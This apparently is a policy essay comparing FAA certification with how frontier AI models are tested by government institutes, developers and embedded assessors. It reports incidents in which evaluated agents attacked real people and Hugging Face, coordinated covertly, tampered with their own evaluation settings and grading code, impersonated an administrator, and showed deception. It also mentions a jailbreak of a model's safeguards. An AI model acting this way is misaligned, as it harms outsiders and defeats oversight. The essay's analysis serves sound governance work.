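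AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on 1 October, it was able to resume most of its work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs them. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which had been standard in cyber tests.

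In September AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations where a similar attack was possible, and found that the model attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Would the FAA's risk process have prevented it?

The FAA's written process for risky flight tests requires someone outside the project to approve any plan rated medium or high risk before precautions are taken into account. AISI had security rules and had its experiments reviewed in advance, but the review it described in 2024 was mainly about whether the results would be sound.

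If AISI had used the FAA's grid and listed "an agent attacks someone outside the test" as a hazard, it would have needed its own severity scale, because the FAA's levels refer to injuries and damaged aircraft. Even if staff had rated the result as hazardous and the chance as only remote, the risk would have been medium, and an outsider would have had to approve the plan. That person might well have asked why the agents needed access to the whole internet when, according to AISI, the access was meant to let them download tools.

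The process works only if somebody thinks of the hazard. AISI said it hadn't expected agents to target real people. A team that thought this almost impossible could have rated the risk as low and approved its own test.

Two other FAA rules would probably have helped more. One lets anyone on a test flight stop it, but AISI had no monitoring designed to detect its agents' misbehaviour as it happened between 25 and 28 July. The other requires crews to stop a test and reassess it if the risk is greater than they thought. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. An institute could fix this by requiring staff to reassess the risk for every new model, even if the test hasn't changed.

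Safety precautions can make an AI test less informative than they would a flight test. An aircraft that stalls at a safe height behaves much as it would near the ground, so the FAA can set a minimum altitude without losing much information. An AI agent tested on a simulated internet, isolated from the real one, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

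## When developers test their own models

The developer of a new frontier model tests it whether or not AISI or CAISI does. The developer also writes the standard, reports the results and decides whether to release the model. An ODA unit also works for the company it checks, but it applies public rules under authority that the FAA can withdraw.

Self-testing has stopped at least one major release. But in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked another company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside their offices, on terms the companies largely control.

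### From safety framework to release

A developer starts by writing a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework but lets them choose their own risk thresholds.

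A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add protections or hold the model back. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers areas such as biology and cyberattacks. These thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than numbers like the 61-knot stall speed. For biology, OpenAI tries to judge whether a model could help a motivated beginner get much closer to doing dangerous work competently.

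The developer's staff run the tests, sometimes with outside help. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists tried their own biological scenarios on helpful-only models before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model would help a beginner compared with an expert like themselves.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as dangerous as possible, so that it could estimate what an attacker could do with the model. Few organisations outside the largest AI companies can run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiment. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

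The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report that usually comes out with the model. It resembles an applicant's report of its own flight tests, except that it doesn't need a regulator's acceptance. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover some unreleased models. The section on misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as eight claims and includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the assessment.

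Finally, the company's managers decide whether to release the model.

### A threshold that the company can change

Anthropic tracks the danger that AI could automate AI research and speed up progress beyond what people can manage. In February 2026 the company reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with this conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

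By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. In its public report, the company said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a fuller version, which METR read in private, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

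In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Developers can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, since a definition from 2024 may not suit a 2026 model. The FAA changes its rules too. But if an aircraft stalled at 60.9 knots, the manufacturer couldn't raise the 61-knot limit, and the FAA would see the exact figure instead of just a statement that the aircraft hadn't reached the limit.

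### How a test team compares with an ODA unit

| | ODA unit | AI developer's test team |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the standard | Public airworthiness rules | Mostly the company's own framework |
| Approval of testers | The FAA approves each new member who works on type certificates | The company chooses them |
| Protection from interference | A federal ban on interference by supervisors, with civil penalties | Company policy, employment law and some whistleblower laws |
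| Duty to report to government | The manufacturer discloses safety-critical systems and changes during certification | The developer reports certain serious incidents under Californian and EU law |

ODA unit members have narrow protections, but AI testers mostly have less protection. SB 53, as passed, bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the appropriate people inside the company. It doesn't list reports to private assessors such as METR as protected.

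SB 53 also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but this mostly applies after something has gone wrong. An aircraft manufacturer has to disclose dangerous features while the FAA can still refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas California does not certify AI models.

An AI company could voluntarily copy much of the ODA system. For example, it could let an outside body approve its senior testers and investigate claims of interference. But it would still lack a public standard, and it could cancel the arrangement when a test threatened an important release.

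### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

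OpenAI's delay of the model is strong evidence that self-testing can work, because no American regulator could have refused the model a certificate and the delay set OpenAI back in its race with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

This is still only one case, and OpenAI could have relaxed the standards because it set them itself. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. A company under less scrutiny might have released a model with the same results. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

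### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents that it believed were isolated from one another. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

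Some agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. According to the company, on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This is a particular problem for self-testing because an agent, unlike an aircraft, may be able to change the settings of its own test, which could spoil the evidence managers use to decide on a release.

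OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting METR investigate and publish. METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed to a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed factual information about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But the public got this information only because OpenAI cooperated.

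OpenAI was apparently less open about another incident, in which its agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and impersonated an administrator. Moody (2026) reported in Techdirt that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months before disclosing it.

Government testers made similar mistakes. AISI's agents acted against real people in the same month, so the test wouldn't necessarily have been safer if a government institute had run it. The stronger criticism of self-testing is that OpenAI alone decided how much risk to accept on behalf of Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part.

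### Why assessors moved inside

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo gave two other reasons for working inside companies: some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before releasing them, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

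Developers also had a lot of control over what early outside assessors could publish. In 2025 OpenAI required assessors to submit their work for written approval, and under its sample contract, the terms of the agreement were confidential. The company said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint exercise in which several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

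In October 2026, METR published a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic hadn't redacted anything and that they hadn't changed any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it. That is reassuring about this case, but readers would probably never have seen the review if Anthropic had used its veto.

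### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person METR team had started work. The company compared the team to bank examiners who work inside a bank.

EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic gave the METR team office space, company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower publishing rights.

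Three weeks later, METR published its first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published its main conclusions about risk freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

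The redactions may well be justified. A detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same, which is the danger METR was investigating. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its argument. Aviation regulators also keep manufacturers' data confidential, but the FAA can act on what it sees, whereas METR can only tell the public that it is worried.

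### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and delays before publication.

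| Assessor | Scope of the work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, assessing risk | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, checking whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, plus a planned test of its monitors | METR publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
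| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its own report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets rewards for doing well.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Under these terms, Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many records of earlier tests, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

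Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This reverses the arrangement in an ODA, where the government approves the people the company chooses. Some screening is reasonable, because these people will see valuable secrets, but the company shouldn't be able to use it to keep out a tough assessor.

Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the complete, unredacted findings. This is a useful safeguard because a manager can't hide a bad result from the board by redacting the public report. However, the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

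The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these terms. If Apollo Research is right that some of the most serious risks arise before release, Transluce may learn about the models that matter most and be unable to tell the public what it found.

Apollo's terms are stronger in some ways. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research also stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

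Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors can talk to freely. If any other employee contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Boeing put similar limits on its unit members' contact with the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes, and Congress has since banned such limits. Assessors often learn which documents to ask for through informal conversations, so OpenAI's rule could make its assessors less effective even if they can read thousands of files.

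In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised this rule and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

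OpenAI's terms are an improvement on 2025, but they don't yet meet Altman's promise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements. A six-week pilot can test whether the arrangement works, but it can't provide continuous assessment.

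### Can an assessor be independent of its host?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff are too close to people at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

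Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, since it can't order the company to change anything and the company can end the arrangement. The social ties are a problem too, although people who understand frontier AI will often know others who work on it, as aviation regulators know engineers at Boeing.

METR's reports are evidence that it can be a meaningful check on Anthropic. It publicly disputed the company's evidence in May and the company's reading of a threshold in November. Both findings were uncomfortable, but neither required Anthropic to cancel a model. A harder test would be if METR wanted to publish a finding that could stop a major release.

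Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor can check. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training how to pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also notes that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

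"Audit" can be a misleading word for this work because an ODA unit member can check a stall speed against a limit, while METR often has to help work out what a reasonable limit would be. At this stage, embedded assessors may be more useful for improving the tests than for certifying the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessors may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

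### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, about five weeks before it announced its four assessors, OpenAI said it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

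The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

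The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both sides could be describing the same conversations accurately. A company has to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. But a company can also write its rules so broadly that any frank conversation with an assessor breaks them.

Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with outside assessors. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an embedded assessor and letting someone outside management judge disputes. When an aircraft manufacturer investigates interference with its unit members, the FAA sees the results, but OpenAI's staff have no equivalent body.

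### Would American bills create delegated authority?

Two American proposals deal with private assessors. One is a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and the other is a confidential draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough", The Next Web reported.

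Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would not have the delegated authority of an ODA unit member, whose refusal to sign a finding holds up the certificate. An evaluator's unfavorable report could give the government evidence for a court case, but it wouldn't stop the release.

Licensing assessors under the FRONTIER Act or any other bill wouldn't be enough to delegate government authority to them either. The government licenses people in many professions without treating their opinions as its own. To resemble an ODA, a law would have to make the assessor's finding count as the government's, let the government withdraw the assessor's authority, and give the finding a legal effect on the release. It would also need a public standard for the assessor to apply.

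A licence could still help by excluding unqualified assessors, requiring the rest to disclose conflicts of interest, and letting the government punish any that signed a false report. It could also go wrong if Congress wrote the requirements around today's tests, or made them so expensive to meet that only large consultancies could qualify.

Who chooses and pays the assessor may matter more than the licence. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR discloses that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its work. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. An assessor can still worry that the company will not hire it again.

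### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required some factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who reported to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the pollution measurements to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

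Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just under the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was modest, but the regulator had changed only how it got its information, not the pollution limits.

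The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can give biased reports when the companies they check choose and pay them. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements may each have helped.

Auditors in Gujarat also had a simpler job than METR. They measured a known pollutant against a numerical limit, and the regulator could punish the plant. METR had to judge whether a roughly twofold research speed-up crossed a threshold that Anthropic wrote, and no regulator could act on its answer. Honest assessors can disagree about such a judgment, and paying them from a central fund wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

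Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified assessors. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Goodfire can't simply replace Transluce, because they do different work. A central fund would be easier to set up. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and it could pay assessors regardless of whether the companies liked the assessors' last report.

Many AI assessors depend on companies more for access than for money. They need the developer to provide the model, its records and people to talk to, whereas a factory auditor can measure emissions at the chimney. If the developer can withdraw that access after a harsh report, paying assessors centrally removes only part of the conflict of interest, and a law would also have to guarantee access.

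Repeat testing may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. CAISI or AISI could rerun a random sample of an assessor's tests on the same version of a model, without telling the assessor in advance which ones. This would show whether the assessor had reported its results accurately, though not whether the model was safe enough to release.

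## Acting on the results and making them public

An aircraft that fails a certification test can't enter service until the manufacturer fixes the problem or accepts a limit on how airlines use the aircraft, but an AI model that does badly in a test by AISI or CAISI can go on sale the same day. In June 2026, however, the US government used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had already released.

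### When an aircraft fails

The FAA mainly responds to a bad result by withholding the type certificate. The manufacturer then changes the design and repeats the test, or can sometimes accept a restriction instead. For example, if the minimum control speed turns out to be 113 knots rather than 108, the manufacturer may be able to keep the rudder design and accept higher take-off speeds, which require longer runways.

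Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict every aircraft of that type. In an emergency, the head of the FAA can issue an order immediately, with or without notice. The FAA used this power to ground the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. European and Chinese regulators had already acted. During the 20-month grounding, Boeing knew which published rules the new design had to meet.

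### When a model fails

AISI and CAISI can report a bad result to the developer and to their own governments, but the developer decides what to do about it. OpenAI chose to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but a developer that thought AISI was exaggerating a danger could release its model unchanged.

Even an alarming test result does not trigger a set response. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people during AISI's tests in July 2026, neither government announced restrictions on the model. That may have been reasonable, since AISI had switched off the filters that protect the public version. But no rule required anyone to decide whether the finding mattered for the public version.

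### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the public product, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and fewer customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

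Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when suing the government for records. The company switched off both models for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality.

The government apparently feared that someone had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* mentions earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

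Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had cooperated with the voluntary system but still lost its product in an evening. A type certificate gives a manufacturer more protection, because the FAA normally has to give its reasons before suspending one, and the holder can appeal.

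On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

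### What the order could and couldn't do

The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations concerns exports for military-intelligence uses.

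The department used these two powers to require a licence before foreigners could have access to the model. Under export law, that includes foreigners inside the United States. Neither power allows the department to ban an unsafe model, so a developer that could reliably check its users' nationality and residence could have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

It isn't clear that the law allowed even this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the second ground odd, because that regulation covers users from specific countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, argued that using a model through a chatbot or programming interface isn't an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in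 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The controls ended too soon for these arguments to be tested much.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order as the compulsory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 had ruled out ten days earlier, though the order was closer to a recall because both models had already been released. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product in 90 minutes has a strong reason to ask the government's permission before its next release. Later that month, another developer, which Protect Democracy identifies as OpenAI, limited a release to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request.

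The United States has an emergency power over AI models, but it is poorly suited to them because it depends on who is using a model instead of how dangerous the model is. Like the European Commission's powers, it is little use against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a clear and transparent process set out in law.

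### Why there is no pass mark

An aircraft passes when the FAA finds that it meets every rule that applies to it. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 helps officials choose which models to examine, so it is more like EASA's level of involvement than the 61-knot stall limit. Suppose the NSA set the threshold at 50% (an invented figure) on its classified hacking benchmark. A model that scored 70%, unlike one that scored 40%, would count as a covered frontier model, and its developer could offer the government early access. The government couldn't use either score to refuse a release.

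Another reason it is hard to set a pass mark for safeguards is that requiring "no jailbreaks" would fail every model on the market. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance, and it expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company has an interest in saying this, but government testers have broken other models' safeguards often enough to make the claim believable.

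A more realistic standard would require the safeguards to survive a certain amount of expert attack. Suppose testers try for 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If successes come at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none is:

e^(−3,000*r*)

This is about 5% when *r* is one in 1,000. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one success per 1,000 hours, but not that it is much lower. If 1,000 equally skilled people each attacked the released model for an hour, the chance that at least one of them would find a universal jailbreak could be as high as 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. A popular model could easily attract 1,000 hours of attacks in its first week.

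A legal standard for safeguards would also have to cover what the developer does after somebody bypasses them. It could require the developer to watch for attacks, keep enough records to investigate them and fix serious weaknesses within a set number of days. Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily, and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. Aviation regulators also rely on reports from aircraft in service, but they had a standard for the aircraft before it carried passengers.

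### What the public gets to see

Anyone can read the rules an airliner has to meet, the special conditions for its novel features, the data sheet that lists its operating limits, and any airworthiness directives. Most of the evidence that the airliner meets the rules is not public, because the drawings, test reports and safety assessments belong to the manufacturer and would help its competitors. After the MAX crashes, a passenger group, Flyers Rights, sued for the technical documents behind the aircraft's return to service, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the FAA could withhold them.

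AISI, by contrast, publishes detailed results for some models, including the number of attempts and the computing budget, but there is no standard to compare them with. It also doesn't publish a full list of the models it has tested. In January 2026, after Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

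By July he was willing to name three companies that gave AISI early access, so the sensitivities can't have been overwhelming. Under the January policy, when AISI publishes nothing about a model, it is hard to tell whether it found no problem, found one too sensitive to describe, or never received the model. AISI could fix this with a public register that lists each model, the test dates and the kind of access, but nothing about the results.

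| | FAA | AISI | CAISSI and the US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Public rules | Some methods public, no pass mark | Classified threshold, unpublished framework |
| List of products tested | Public for certified types | Partial | Partial |
| Test evidence | Mostly confidential | Detailed reports on some models | Public reports mostly halted since June 2026 |
| Official conclusion | A public certificate | A report, if AISI chooses to publish one | Usually private |

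### The halt in American reports

The American centre used to publish more. As CAISI, it released evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told it to pause public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

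Later that month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. During the pause, the centre and AISI still published their joint assessment of China's Kimi K3 in July. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking about this since August.

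The public therefore has a recent American assessment of a leading Chinese model, but not of the American models that far more Americans use. It looks bad for a testing body to publish mostly about foreign competitors, though the government may be right that detailed findings about American models are more sensitive.

Developers may also learn less than they need. Budd noted that the executive order lets the NSA director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. An aircraft manufacturer gets written notice of what failed, but an AI developer might not be told about a weakness it needs to fix.

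### The framework that the White House won't release

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the start date was also missing. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, an official acknowledged that the framework wasn't classified but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

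Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part, the terms they had accepted, the legal basis, and the criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get models early. It didn't ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. It made the request on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is no sign that the White House has released the framework since.

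*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big developers had read the unpublished rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. Giving only some developers access is unfair compared with aviation, where a three-person company designing its first aeroplane can look up the same rules as Boeing.

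There is a good case for keeping some tests and results secret. Developers could train their models on published hacking tasks, and a detailed report on an unfixed weakness could help attackers. Classified tests can also use real vulnerabilities and intelligence about real targets, which makes them more realistic than any test AISI could safely publish.

But these reasons mostly justify keeping the test questions, the threshold and some of the results secret. The administration could already publish who takes part, how officials choose trusted partners and what happens after a bad result, while keeping every hacking task classified.

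### Who CAISSI answers to

A government tester has to be independent of politicians as well as companies. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story about CAISI's informal reporting to the White House. The story relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry.

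The White House's involvement seems to have begun months earlier. According to Reuters, which cited The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross around April to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the later plan to move three senior staff.

Closer ties to the White House could plausibly bring CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money. The centre is tiny, and a worrying result is useful only if somebody with power reads it. White House pressure also works on companies, as it did on Meta. But an official who can get a finding noticed can also ask for it to be softened, or made harsher for a company that is out of favour.

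In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as R Street recounts. There is no public evidence that the June export order was retaliation, but outsiders can't rule it out because the government never published its technical evidence. Publishing that evidence would also have protected the officials, if they acted for good reasons.

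Politics affects aviation regulation too. President Trump, for example, personally announced the grounding of the MAX. But the FAA's head has a five-year term, and the agency has to cite public rules for its decisions, so an engineer or a court can ask which rule a political decision relied on. CAISI has neither protection, and its informal new reporting line makes this worse because there may be no record of who asked for a change to a report.

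### Should the NSA check its own threshold?

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the NSA with the expertise and authority to catch a mistake.

The Brennan Center points out that the NSA shares responsibility for the classified benchmark with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, so it may not be able to challenge the NSA much.

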